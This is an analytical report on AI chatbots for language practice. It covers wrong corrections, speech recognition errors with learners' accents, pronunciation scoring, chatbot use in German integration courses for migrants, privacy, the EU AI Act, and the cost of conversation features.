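Some corrections are wrong because the chatbot treats a regional or informal form as an error. A student in Buenos Aires who writes "vos tenés razón" ("you're right") is using the ordinary local form, and changing it to "tú tienes razón" wrongly suggests that it is bad Spanish. In English, "I just ate" is normal in American speech, but a British textbook may require "I've just eaten". "Me and my sister went" is common in conversation but would lose marks in an exam.

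*AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) argues that generative AI has reopened old disputes about who decides what counts as good English. Ideas about correct language often come from what people think of a group of speakers rather than from evidence of how the language is used. The paper cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models were more likely to assign less prestigious jobs to speakers of African American English. A model with this bias may also be too quick to mark these speakers' grammar as wrong, but the study did not test corrections.

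The correction tests discussed above do not measure this problem separately. If the human annotators preferred the standard form, a program that changed a regional one would even gain points. Learners need the standard form for most exams and formal writing, so the most useful feedback would include where an expression is appropriate, for example that "me and my sister" is fine with friends but not in an essay.

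Telling the chatbot which variety of the language to teach may help, but a general instruction is not enough. When Meng asked ChatGPT to consider the learner's cultural background, its responses showed no clear improvement in that respect.

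## Speech recognition and learners' accents

Spoken practice has a source of wrong feedback that typed practice does not, because a chatbot that works from a speech recognition transcript treats the transcript as the learner's own words.

### When the software mishears

If a learner of English says "We live near the station" with too long a vowel, the software may transcribe it as "We leave near the station." The chatbot may then explain the difference between "leave" and "live", although the learner chose the right verb and needed advice about the vowel.

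Speech recognition software can also remove a learner's real mistakes before the chatbot receives them. *LearnerVoice* (2024), a collection of spontaneous speech by learners of English, includes a speaker who said "I seems to be affected". A version of Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, transcribed this as "I seem to be affected". A chatbot that receives this transcript has nothing to correct and may even praise the sentence. Whisper chooses words partly by their sound and partly by which words usually follow one another, and the second criterion favours correct grammar.

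Speech recognisers often correct learners' errors without marking the change. *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language* (2024) tracks the 20 errors that young learners made most often. The large version of Whisper kept 67% of them and corrected 26%, while a recogniser trained to keep errors kept 83% and corrected 15%. When a learner wrongly said "have", Whisper wrote "has" 23% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the other recogniser. Transcripts can also omit pronunciation errors. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), a Dutch recording broke off before the end of the word *blazen* ("to blow"), but the software wrote the whole word.

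Showing learners the transcript helps with "leave", because they know which word they meant. It helps less with "I seem", because a learner who thinks "I seems" is correct may not notice the missing "s".

Speech recognition can also disrupt a conversation by mistaking which language the learner is speaking. If the software labels a Spanish speaker's English sentence "I'd like a table for two" as Catalan, the transcript comes out as nonsense and the chatbot answers in a language the learner is not practising. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this confusion in a program that distinguishes about 4,000 languages. The program recognised 93% of the clips in one collection of non-native English as English, but only 57% in another and 14% in a collection of Indian-accented English.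 It often chose the speaker's first language or a related one, such as Catalan for Spanish speakers. A mathematical adjustment that removed the influence of the first language raised recognition of Indian-accented English by 51 to 71 percentage points.

A practice app can avoid most of this by setting the language in advance. But beginners often mix languages, for example to ask for a missing word. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (Kellert, Harish and colleagues, 2026) tested six recogniser set-ups on speech from online Spanish lessons for English speakers. All six made more errors when a speaker mixed Spanish and English than when the speaker used only Spanish.

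### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure recognition accuracy by word error rate. A person writes down exactly what the speaker said, and a program compares this reference with the software's transcript. It counts substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word), then divides the total by the number of words in the reference.

| Learner | Yesterday | I | go | to | the | market | | with | my | sister |
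|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yesterday | I | went | to | | market | and | with | my | sister |

The transcript has one substitution, one deletion and one insertion, and the learner said nine words:

(1 + 1 + 1) / 9 ≈ 33%

Some studies use match error rate instead, which also counts the insertion in the denominator (3 / 10 = 30%) and so never exceeds 100%.

Both measures treat all errors alike. Omitting "the" from the transcript hardly affects the conversation, but changing "go" to "went" hides the learner's mistake, so the chatbot could not correct it. If that were the only error, the word error rate would be just 11%. *Beyond WER* (2026) raises a similar problem with hesitations. Learners use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers, but Whisper transcribes only 56% of disfluent words correctly, according to earlier research the paper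 cites. A program that judges fluency from such a transcript would miss much of the evidence.

### Accent, proficiency and age

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) tested five leading recognisers on 100 short sentences, each read aloud by 24 non-native speakers. Four Americans provided a comparison.

| First language | Match error rate, best to worst system |
|---|---|
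| American English | 0.6% to 0.8% |
| Hindi | 2.0% to 3.9% |
| Korean | 3.3% to 6.1% |
| Spanish | 4.6% to 8.5% |
| Arabic | 4.7% to 8.2% |
| Chinese | 5.3% to 8.6% |
| Vietnamese | 12.1% to 16.5% |

The choice of recogniser affected error rates less than the speaker's first language did. Even the best system made about three times as many errors with Hindi speakers as with Americans, and about 17 times as many with Vietnamese speakers. Men had a higher error rate than women (6.9% against 5.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Each language group had only two men and two women, so one strong accent could shift a group's average considerably. The speakers also read common words in a laboratory, producing speech that is easier to transcribe than conversation.

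The Speak & Improve data are closer to chatbot practice, because learners answered open questions alone on their own devices. They come from a free speaking-practice website run with the University of Cambridge. *Speak & Improve Challenge 2025* (Qian, Knill and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that used the data, for developers of speech recognition and automatic feedback. The baseline system, the small version of Whisper, had a word error rate of 10.4%, under scoring that did not penalise software for leaving out hesitations.

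That average covers learners whose error rates differ widely by proficiency. On a separate part of the same data, *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (Sun, Zhu and Shi, 2025) found an error rate of nearly 17% at level A2 and under 8% at C1. A ten-word sentence from an A2 learner would contain one or two recognition errors on average. The rate is probably higher still for complete beginners, but the data include only answers that examiners graded A2 or above.

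Further training on learners' speech can widen the gap between proficiency levels. When Sun and colleagues trained Whisper on the Speak & Improve recordings, the overall error rate fell from 10.2% to 9.2%, but the rate for A2 speakers, who had supplied only 2.7% of the words, rose by about a fifth. The retrained model often inserted words they had not said, most often "and". A developer who checks only the average could therefore release an update that makes the app worse for its least proficient users. The researchers then also trained the model to estimate each speaker's level and added copies of the A2 recordings with short stretches of sound masked. The overall rate fell to 7.2%, with the largest improvement for A2 speakers.

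Error rates can be much higher in other languages. Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025), in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, used recordings of people reading Dutch aloud and talking to a machine.

| Speakers of Dutch | Word error rate, standard Whisper | After training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Native children | 26.1% | 5.0% |
| Non-native children | 38.5% | 10.9% |
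| Non-native adults | 42.1% | 14.0% |
| Native speakers aged 65 and over | 28.7% | 10.0% |

Accent alone does not explain the 42.1%, since the same software also did badly with older native speakers. The improvement after training is large, but the researchers do not say whether any speakers appeared in both the training and the test data. If some did, a new learner should expect more errors than the last column shows.

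In the Spanish lessons that Kellert and colleagues studied, the best recogniser, a commercial one from Meta, got 22.9% of learners' words and 12.8% of instructors' words wrong. Zoom's video-call captions got 54.3% and 29.0% wrong. Training an openly available recogniser on less than 16 hours of similar lessons cut its error rate on learners' speech from 38.8% to 24.0%, and adding larger collections of other bilingual and learner speech did not reduce it further. Recognition should be more accurate when a chatbot talks with one person, because live lessons have several speakers and frequent switches of language. For Swedish, *You don't understand me!* (2024) compares three recognisers on native and second-language speakers, and notes that few systematic studies have examined the gap between the two groups.

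### How software scores pronunciation

Most pronunciation scoring starts with a text that the learner reads aloud, so the software knows which sounds to expect. It usually matches each expected sound to a stretch of the recording, and a speech model estimates how probable each possible sound is there. A common score, called goodness of pronunciation, compares the expected sound with the most probable one. Suppose a learner reads "ship", and the model gives the short vowel a probability of 0.2 and the vowel of "sheep" 0.7. In one simple version, the score is the logarithm of the ratio:

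ln(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ −1.25

The score is zero when the expected sound is also the most probable one. Developers can set a threshold, perhaps −1, below which the app reports a mispronunciation, or fit a formula that converts the scores into marks like those human raters give.

A pronunciation score depends on how the speech model represents each sound. *Evaluating Logit-Based GOP Scores for Mispronunciation Detection* (2025) compares one such score with human ratings of English read by Mandarin speakers. For several vowels, including the weak vowel that begins "about", the software flagged far more mispronunciations than the raters did. Learners who followed this feedback would practise sounds that people already accept.

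Free conversation is harder to score because there is no set text to compare the learner's speech with. *HiPPO* (2025) simulates this by using a recogniser's transcript in place of the text. If a learner means "ship" but says "sheep", and the recogniser writes "sheep", the scorer compares the sound with the wrong word and marks the pronunciation as correct.

### Agreement with human raters

Pronunciation-scoring software agrees with human raters more closely on whole sentences than on single sounds. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment*, report a correlation of 0.9 with human scores after fine-tuning, but a rank correlation of about 0.6. The correlation can be high because the software separates very poor readings from good ones, while the rank correlation depends more on ordering similar readings correctly. For single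 sounds, the highest correlation reported in 2025 on a widely used English test set was 0.69, according to *Enhancing GOP in CTC-Based Mispronunciation Detection with Phonological Knowledge* (2025).

Human raters also disagree. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters each scored 140 speech samples. On average, one rater's scores had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the mean scores of all 80, so software that reaches 0.7 may be more reliable than one teacher. The standard is higher when specialists judge individual sounds. In *Harf-Speech* (2026), which covers Arabic, Microsoft's commercial pronunciation scorer had correlations of 0.53 to 0.67 with three speech-language pathologists, who agreed more closely with one another.

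A good overall speaking score does not prove that the software assessed pronunciation. The basic scoring system in the Speak & Improve challenge used only transcripts, yet 73% of its scores were within half a grade of the examiners'.

### Being understood or sounding native

Goodness-of-pronunciation scores are higher for speech that resembles the recordings used to train the model. According to *A Perception-Based L2 Speech Intelligibility Indicator* (2025), mainstream recognisers are usually trained on native or widespread accents. The paper argues that learners need to know whether their accent hinders communication, since accented speech is often perfectly intelligible and about three quarters of English speakers are not native. *Read to Hear* (2025) adds that an app that puts too much weight on sounding native may mark understandable speech as wrong and push learners to lose their accent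 for no practical benefit.

The best argument for a native standard is that it stays the same whoever is listening. *Modeling L1 Influence on L2 Pronunciation* (2025) explains that how easily people understand a learner depends partly on how familiar they are with the accent. Some learners also want to sound native. But sounding native and being understood call for different advice. In a 2010 study that the paper cites, speaking rate and the length of uninterrupted speech predicted how easily listeners understood a learner, whereas pitch range and word stress mainly affected how strong the accent seemed. Later research gives more weight to accurate vowels and consonants.

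Intelligibility is a better default goal for a practice app than a native-like accent. The software could correct only sounds that distinguish words, such as the vowels in "ship" and "sheep", and leave the rest of the accent alone unless the learner asks. Correct recognition is only a rough test of intelligibility, because a recogniser trained on many accents may correctly transcribe speech that a human listener would not understand.

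### Models that take in speech directly

In *Unlocking Large Audio-Language Models for Interactive Language Learning*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that process audio directly detect the mispronunciations that a speech recogniser would correct. They used 900 recordings of non-native speakers reading English sentences.

| System | Share of mispronounced words found | Share of reported words that were really mispronounced |
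|---|---|---|
| Recogniser followed by a language model (ten combinations) | 3% to 18% | 48% to 58% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 41% | 53% |
| Best speech model trained for the task | 88% | 49% |

In the chains, larger recognisers generally hid more errors than smaller ones of the same type, probably because they were better at working out the intended word. Direct models found more errors, but about half of the words they flagged were correct. Even with the specially trained model, learners would practise slightly more correct words than mispronounced ones. Liu and colleagues tested only reading aloud, and GPT-4o-Audio is no longer a leading model.

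Giving a direct model the text a learner was supposed to say can make it less sensitive to what the learner actually said. *Beyond Acoustic Sparsity and Linguistic Bias* (2026) calls this the "Linguistic Trap". Even when the researchers indicated where the errors were, the language model often failed to identify the sound the speaker had made and relied on the expected text instead.

Evidence is mixed on whether direct models understand accents better. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) compares systems that translate English into Nigerian languages. One chain's average translation score fell from 48 with British speakers to 30 with Nigerian ones, while direct models were much less affected. But in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), models' answers to spoken questions varied less with the speaker's accent when the models transcribed the question first. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* also reports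 that chains did better in background noise.

These results may differ because a system's handling of accents depends mainly on the component that converts sound into a form the language model can use, which both designs need. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reaches that conclusion after finding that most direct models struggled with some accents. A direct model is therefore worth trying when other software handles a learner's accent badly, but it may not solve the problem. Direct models have a clearer advantage in detecting mispronunciations, but they raise false alarms, so they are better suited to suggesting words to check with a teacher than to marking speech right or wrong.

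## Chatbot practice in language courses for adult migrants

Most of the studies so far recruited students, who were learning a second language for a course, an exam or future plans. Adult migrants need the language to describe a pain to a doctor or understand a landlord's letter, and in many countries they must also pass a test to stay permanently. Wrong corrections and misheard accents could harm them more than other learners, yet many of them have nobody else to practise with. Germany is a useful example because it has a large national integration course programme and restricted access to it in 2026.

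### What the German course demands

The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) oversees the courses. According to BAMF's *The content and stages of the procedure*, the general course has 600 lessons of German followed by 100 on German law, history and values. A lesson lasts 45 minutes, according to *Integration and vocational language courses*, a guide from the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (federal employment agency), so the language part takes 450 hours. Fast learners can take 400 lessons of German instead, and special courses offer up to 900. Learners practise phone calls, forms and job applications, many of which they could rehearse with a chatbot.

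The integration course aims to bring participants to B1. Its final language test, the Deutsch-Test für Zuwanderer (DTZ, "German test for immigrants"), places each candidate at B1, at A2 or below A2. Migrants generally need B1 for a permanent settlement permit and for citizenship, and the DTZ result counts as proof. People who paid the full contribution of 1,603 euros can reclaim half if they pass the DTZ and the other final test within two years, according to Bremen's *Apply for admission to the integration course*.

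The German federal government's *Bilanz der Integrationskurse und des Deutsch-Tests für Zuwanderer* (2026), a reply to parliamentary questions, gives the results for three years.

| Year | People tested | B1 | A2 | Below A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 294,372 | 55.9% | 33.0% | 11.2% |
| 2024 | 320,343 | 56.3% | 32.0% | 11.6% |
| 2025 | 318,550 | 55.0% | 32.2% | 12.8% |

Among people who had taken the course only once, the share reaching B1 seems to have dropped from 68.9% to 54.4% over the same period, while the overall rate barely changed. Much of that drop is probably an artefact, because people who failed in 2023 have had time to repeat the course and so now count as repeaters, while many who failed in 2025 have not.

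These rates cover only people who took the test. Of the 409,785 people who left a course in 2025, 39% had met its goal, which for most courses means reaching B1 and passing the orientation test. Another 31% had missed at least one of the two tests and shown no course activity for nine months, up from 25% in 2023. Some of them will come back, and some attended to the end but skipped one exam. Success also varies widely by nationality. About 49% of the Iranians who left in 2025 had met the goal, compared with 21% of the Somalis.

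A candidate who finishes at A2 now has fewer ways to continue. The government also funds vocational language courses, and 28,766 people started one at A2 or B1 level in 2024, but no courses at those levels began in 2025.

A modest gain from extra practice could therefore matter. If test scores follow a bell curve and chatbot practice raised everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations, the cautious estimate from the meta-analyses, the share reaching B1 would rise from 55% to about 66%, or some 35,000 more people a year. That is close to a best case, because spoken practice carries over only weakly to writing, which the DTZ also tests. In the speaking part, candidates work in pairs and have to plan something together, and a chatbot that asks nearly all the questions prepares them poorly for that.

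### Fewer places since February 2026

On 9 February 2026, BAMF told course providers in a circular that it would stop admitting people who have no legal entitlement to a place. Because courses are long, each admission also commits money from later budgets, according to a summary of the circular by the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). The government had expected 129,500 participants without an entitlement in 2026, about 40% of all participants, according to the Bundesregierung's *Aussetzung der Zulassungen zu Integrationskursen nach § 44 Absatz 4 des Aufenthaltsgesetzes* (2026). They included 55,800 asylum seekers, 27,400 citizens of other EU countries and 16,700 refugees from Ukraine.

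Admissions had fallen sharply before the announcement. BAMF approved 19,018 applications in January 2025 and 520 in January 2026. By the end of February, 25,762 applications were waiting for a decision. People already on a course could finish it. When Green members of parliament asked what would replace the lost places, the government pointed to introductory courses for asylum seekers, which teach some basic German, and said it planned no other language programmes.

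The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, called on the government to withdraw the stop. In July the government announced a partial reopening from 1 August. MiGAZIN's *NRW zeigt Weg zum Integrationskurs für Asylsuchende trotz Hürden* (2026) reports that Ukrainians with temporary protection and certain German and EU citizens now have priority, while asylum seekers and people with certain kinds of toleration (suspended deportation) do not. Adult education centres, the largest providers, reject the new rules. The Deutscher Volkshochschul-Verband objects in its *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Volkshochschul-Verbands e.V.* that the rules tie priority to taking up a job for the first time and put women who are raising children at a disadvantage.

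In October the state of North Rhine-Westphalia told its local authorities about a way around the restriction. A social welfare office may oblige an asylum seeker on benefits to attend a course, which entitles them to a federally funded place if a course has one free. Asylum seekers cannot demand to be obliged, and those who are obliged risk a benefit cut if they miss lessons without good reason.

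Funding for the courses will probably stay short. Parliament gave them 1.064 billion euros for 2026. In a September press release, *Grünen-Migrationsexpertin fordert mehr Mittel für Integrationskurse* (2026), the Green politician Filiz Polat criticises the interior ministry's plan to halve the funds. Müller's *Zweite Lesung des Haushaltsgesetzes 2027 und des Finanzplans des Bundes* (2026) reports that parliament voted on the 2027 budget in second reading on 27 November. The final sum may differ from the ministry's plan.

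For tens of thousands of people, the realistic alternative to a chatbot in 2026 has been no course. Comparing chatbot practice with no instruction is therefore more relevant than usual, and evidence about these learners is more valuable.

### A WhatsApp service in Queensland

Few studies have set out to measure language gains from messaging practice among migrants. In one of them, researchers gave newly arrived migrants in Australia access to Chatloop, a language service on WhatsApp, alongside their lessons in the national Adult Migrant English Program. The study had 31 participants at two public colleges in Queensland. The researchers collected data on changes in participants' English proficiency and interviewed them about the service.

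The participants who used Chatloop believed that it had significantly improved their reading and writing. They also felt that it had helped them adapt to Australian life and strengthened their social connections. They liked being able to use it at any hour and valued its information on how Australians communicate. The study's published summary gives no test scores to compare with these judgements, and learners can misjudge their own progress, as many Duolingo users did with their listening. Even with test scores, a sample of 31 would have been too small to settle whether Chatloop improved their English. If the sample were split into two equal groups, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

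It is unclear whether a person or a program answered the learners. The researchers call Chatloop an interactive learning service and do not describe it as a chatbot, so it could have used human tutors, automatic replies or a mixture. This matters a lot for the finding on social connections, since messaging Chatloop gave learners a social connection only if a person was replying. Either way, the study is not evidence about today's chatbots, because it appeared in July 2022, months before ChatGPT. It supports the narrower claim that some new arrivals will use a messaging service for practice if it reaches them through an app they already have.

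### Toolkits and apps since then

Later projects for migrants have mostly produced materials for teachers. AI4Integration is a toolkit for volunteers, many without teacher training, who teach migrants and refugees. It suggests practising a visit to the doctor, a job application or a conversation with a child's teacher. It also suggests using AI to plan lessons, generate dialogues and give feedback on pronunciation. Volunteers remain the conversation partners. The toolkit reports no measurement of learning.

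Akelius is a much larger project, a free app for 14 languages that UNICEF has taken to 20 countries, but it is not a conversation partner. A tutor at the Catholic University in Brescia partly compares it to Duolingo because learners work through it step by step, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Tirocinanti UniCatt pionieri dell’app per superare le disparità linguistiche*. About a hundred Italian school institutes have adopted it since 2021, mainly for primary pupils and their parents, and teachers also use it to send homework and contact families. A UNICEF specialist told student teachers in November 2026 that it had proved effective for autonomy, participation and motivation. The article gives no test results to show whether learners' Italian improved.

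Migrants also use general chatbots outside organised projects. In *Language, migration, and ChatGPT*, Catapang (2025) describes people using ChatGPT for government procedures, medical consultations and everyday exchanges for which they once had to rely on other people. Catapang examines access and risk but does not measure learning.

There seems to be no published controlled trial of a language-model chatbot with adult migrants. Research on this group has rarely used controlled trials. Levine and Mallows observe in *Language Learning of Adult Migrants in Europe* (2021) that most studies use surveys or ethnography, and only a few look at how migrants acquire particular parts of a language.

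### Why results from students may not carry over

The students in the chatbot trials were used to studying and taking tests, and most had learned English at school for years. An integration course may include both a Ukrainian engineer and someone who left school at ten or who reads a different script. The gap between the Iranian and Somali results suggests how much learners in the same programme can differ. Learners who have difficulty reading can hardly use a written chat.

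Speech recognition errors are also a problem in spoken practice. They are more common with less proficient speakers and can be much more common in languages other than English. A beginner in an integration course is more like the non-native adults in the Dutch recordings than like a Korean undergraduate with a high English score.

Adult migrants also have less time to practise. Even the volunteers in the Korean trial practised little with the chatbot, and a parent with a job and official letters to deal with may well practise less. In a course where attendance is compulsory, a teacher could set aside time for the chatbot, but that time would come out of lessons.

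Other differences may favor adult migrants. The meta-analyses offer tentative evidence that beginners gain more. A migrant who rehearses a phone call to a nursery in the morning can make the real call that afternoon, which few students of English in Vietnam or Iran can do. Motivation may be higher when a settlement permit depends on the result, but anxiety may be too. The student trials can't show which set of differences matters more.

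Germany could measure the effect of chatbot practice at fairly low cost, because hundreds of thousands of learners there already take the same test. BAMF or a group of providers could offer a chatbot to a random half of the learners in a set of courses and compare how many in each group reach B1. The trial would need about 1,530 test-takers in each group, or around 1% of those who sit the DTZ in a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 55% to 60%. It would need more if it randomized whole classes instead of individual learners.

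### Rehearsing an appointment with a partner who invents the rules

Role play is the most obvious use of a chatbot for migrants, and also the one in which a factual error in fluent language can harm the learner outside the course. For example, a learner might practise a call to the immigration office with the chatbot playing the clerk. The chatbot might say, in perfect German, that the learner can come in to renew a residence permit after it expires, although the holder has to apply before then. The learner, who has a real permit, may not realise that the advice was only part of the role play.

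Rules also change faster than models are updated. In 2025 a chatbot could correctly have told an asylum seeker to apply to BAMF for a place on an integration course, but from February 2026 that advice would have led to a refusal. The rules changed again for some groups in August, and since October the correct advice in North Rhine-Westphalia has been to ask the welfare office. A chatbot without access to current local information could not take these changes into account.

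Medical role plays carry a similar risk when the learner really is ill. A chatbot playing a pharmacist may recommend a dose, and a learner with a headache may take it. Catapang warns that such errors can create serious difficulties for migrants who depend on reliable guidance, especially when they have little time or knowledge of the institutions. The statistics experiment suggests that learners may not notice the errors.

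In a role play, the chatbot may misinform learners when they ask the doctor or clerk it is playing for information. When a learner describes where it hurts, since when and how badly, the chatbot only has to understand and ask the next question. A teacher can therefore design a role play in which the learner mostly supplies information, or give the chatbot the office's current leaflet and tell it to refer every other question to an adviser. BAMF lists a migration advice service for adults that answers such questions. Dropping role play altogether would be an overreaction, because learners have to make these calls whether or not they have rehearsed them.

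### Personal histories

Language courses begin with the learner's own life. Beginners learn to give their name, their country and their children's ages, and practising the past tense can lead them to describe how they migrated. A sensible teacher notices when a question about last year is painful and moves on, but a chatbot instructed to be friendly and keep the conversation going is likely to ask for more details.

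A company may then keep what the learner says on its servers. A refugee's transcript could include an illness, a religion, a political party or the address of relatives who stayed behind. EU data protection law specially protects information about health, religion and political opinions, but a learner at A2 cannot be expected to understand a privacy notice in German.

Asylum seekers have an additional reason to be careful, because the authorities judge their claims partly on whether their accounts are consistent. Learners with little German often get dates and tenses wrong. "They arrest my brother" could refer to last week or to five years ago. If a practice transcript reached the authorities or a court, a grammatical mistake could look like a contradiction. This is not a documented case, but it is a possibility to guard against. Voice recordings are also a concern, because *AI Twin* needed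 about 30 seconds of speech to copy a voice, and Catapang counts impersonation among the risks that affect migrants unevenly.

Courses can reduce most of these risks cheaply. A teacher can hand out role cards with invented names and biographies, which also give learners more varied vocabulary than their own life stories would. The course provider can run the chatbot through its own account, so learners don't need to register, and can require by contract that the company delete recordings and not train on them. These measures don't protect people who practise at home with a free consumer app, and there may be more of them after the 2026 cuts.

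### Less contact with local people

A chatbot could cost migrants contact with people in two ways, and the evidence on both is thin.

The first risk is that a ministry short of money might treat a cheap chatbot as a substitute for lessons. The trials do not support that. The ones in which chatbots did well mostly compared them with pair work or a few hours of tutoring over several weeks. None compared them with a 450-hour course in which a teacher decides what comes next, explains the rules in order and finds out why someone has stopped attending. Teachers and classmates also share information that isn't in the syllabus, such as which doctor speaks Arabic or who is hiring.

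The second is that learners themselves might choose the easier partner. Someone who is nervous about speaking German can spend an evening hour with a chatbot instead of going to a conversation group. That person would probably get fewer turns than with a classmate, and wouldn't get the social invitations that can come from meeting people. AI4Integration writes for volunteers who are supposed to be "bridges to new lives", and a learner meets them only by attending.

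It is just as plausible that rehearsal leads to more contact. A learner who has practised asking about a nursery place may be readier to ask a neighbour, and the Chatloop users felt that their social connections had improved. A trial could easily test which effect is stronger by asking participants each month how many conversations they had in German in the previous week, and with whom. Until a trial has done this, it seems a sensible precaution for chatbots to set users a small task with a real person after each session.

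### Who gains most from a chatbot

The best case for using chatbots is with people whom the courses reach late or not at all. Asylum seekers without priority can't choose to enrol, and people with a place may have to wait for their course to start. Practising greetings, numbers and appointments for a few months would not replace the course, but it might let those who are waiting start at a later stage, because providers give every new participant a placement test.

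Work is another obstacle. BAMF treats full-time attendance as the rule and part-time courses as an exception, for example for people with jobs. Yet the interior ministry wants Ukrainians to find work as quickly as possible, according to EUAA's *The Federal Ministry of the Interior published a Q&A on its website*. A cleaner who works early mornings and late evenings may find no course that fits. Parents of small children may have the same problem, and a draft regulation from the interior ministry (BMI, 2024) proposed abolishing the longer special courses for parents, women and young people. Learners in either situation could still practise with a chatbot late at night.

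Adults who were respected professionals in their home country, or whose children already correct their German, may also fear being judged more than students do. The trials provided little evidence that reducing fear improves speaking, but for someone who avoids speaking altogether, saying a first sentence to a chatbot may make it possible to speak to a person.

Speaking time is limited even in a course. If 20 learners share half of a 45-minute lesson, each speaks for about a minute. In fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a learner with a 37% share of the talk speaks for more than five. Pair work would give each learner more time, but pairs are harder to organise when learners range from A1 to almost B1, or when partners share a first language and slip into it.

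These arguments justify offering a chatbot as an extra, with priority for people on waiting lists, but not counting it as a place on a course.

### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classifies AI systems largely by their intended use, so the same language model can be lightly regulated in one course and heavily regulated in another. In education, a system is high-risk if it is intended to decide who gets into a course or which course they attend, assess what level of education someone should receive, evaluate what they have learned, or detect cheating in tests. Systems that evaluate learning are high-risk even when the results are used only to guide the learner's next steps.

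Applied to an integration course, the rules come out roughly as follows.

| Use of the chatbot | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Role play without scores | Not high-risk, but learners must know that they are talking to a machine |
| Placement test that decides the starting stage or a special course | High-risk |
| Marking the speaking part of a final test | High-risk |
| Practice app that scores learners and moves them up or down a level | Probably high-risk |
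| Inferring from the voice whether a learner is nervous or bored | Prohibited |

The Act exempts a tool that performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence a decision. A program that lists a learner's errors for the teacher might qualify, but one that builds a profile of each learner would not, because the exemption never covers profiling. Practice apps are hard to classify because most good language software adapts to the learner, which may involve profiling.

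Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, use suitably representative data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Schools and offices that use such a system must assign people to oversee it. This is sensible for placement, because a teacher who listens to the recording can catch speech recognition errors. Without that check, a Vietnamese speaker could be placed in too low a stage and use limited lessons on things they already knew.

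The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It does not stop a chatbot from responding kindly to a learner who writes "I am sad today", and measuring pauses to judge fluency is not the same as inferring fear. The European Commission's guidelines use language apps as an example. The ban does not apply when someone chooses an emotion-reading app privately, but an educational institution may not require its students to use one. A speech model that reacts to tone of voice could come close to what the ban prohibits, so a course provider should ask what the system does with that information.

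The EU AI Act's ban on inferring emotions has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and Parliament and the member states then both backed 2 December 2027 for uses such as education. A provider that wants a chatbot to place or grade learners should check the current consolidated text for the binding date. The postponement does not affect the emotion ban or the data protection rules that already cover every transcript.

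## Unequal access: money, literacy, digital skills and languages covered

People who can't get a place on a language course could gain a lot from a practice chatbot, but they are more likely than university students to lack money, schooling or a reliable internet connection. Whether chatbots narrow the gap between these learners and more advantaged learners depends on how many people in each group use them and how much each user learns.

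Suppose 60% of well-off learners practise with a chatbot and gain 0.3 standard deviations each, while only 20% of poorer learners do so but gain 0.5 each. These are invented numbers. Averaged over everyone in the group, including those who never use it, the gains are:

0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18 for the well-off learners

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the poorer learners

Poorer users learn more from the chatbot than better-off users do, but the gap between the two groups still grows because too few poorer learners use it. At least 36% of poorer learners would have to use it to keep the gap from growing. Unequal access and unequal benefit are therefore separate problems, and each needs its own evidence.

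### What conversation practice costs

Luis von Ahn, Duolingo's chief executive, wants people with and without money to be able to "use the same system" and believes the app has achieved this (Javed, 2026, *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn on AI, User Motivation, and Expanding Beyond*). That is largely true of the exercises, but Duolingo has offered Video Call, its main conversation feature, only to subscribers. Until 2026, the feature required Max, the most expensive subscription. In a February letter to shareholders, included in its *Form 8-K/A* (2026), the company announced that it would move Video Call to the cheaper Super subscription, making it available to about ten times as many learners.

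Most users still don't have it. According to Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026), 12.7 million of Duolingo's 140.6 million monthly users, about 9%, paid for a subscription in the second quarter of 2026. (The University of Sheffield's figure of 40 million monthly users matches the company's daily count at the end of 2024.) Duolingo sold $996 million of subscriptions in 2025, while its subscribers grew from 9.5 to 12.2 million, so the average subscriber paid about $92 for the year.

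Speak, an app focused on talking, introduced a similar feature in October 2026. Its AI Tutor Calls last 8 to 10 minutes, and the tutor keeps a record of earlier conversations and checks for recurring mistakes. Schenck (2026) gives the prices in *Speak is getting an interactive new way to practice your language skills*.

| Speak subscription | Monthly price | Annual price | AI Tutor Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
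| Premium | $18 | $84 | One trial call |
| Premium Plus | $40 | $165 | Full access |

A year of access costs $165 paid upfront or $480 paid monthly, so learners who can't afford the upfront payment would pay much more.

The cost of providing conversation no longer justifies these prices. Sanders (2026) reports in *What Duolingo (DUOL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that a Video Call used to cost Duolingo about $0.30 and now costs well under $0.01, mainly because the company switched to openly available models. A month of daily calls would therefore have cost the company about $9 per learner before and would cost less than $0.30 now. Duolingo is closing the Max tier, and in February it promised to let free users answer most exercises aloud and to add a free AI speaking lesson. Whether open conversation also becomes free is now a commercial decision, and the company says it is starting to focus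 more on earning money from its users.

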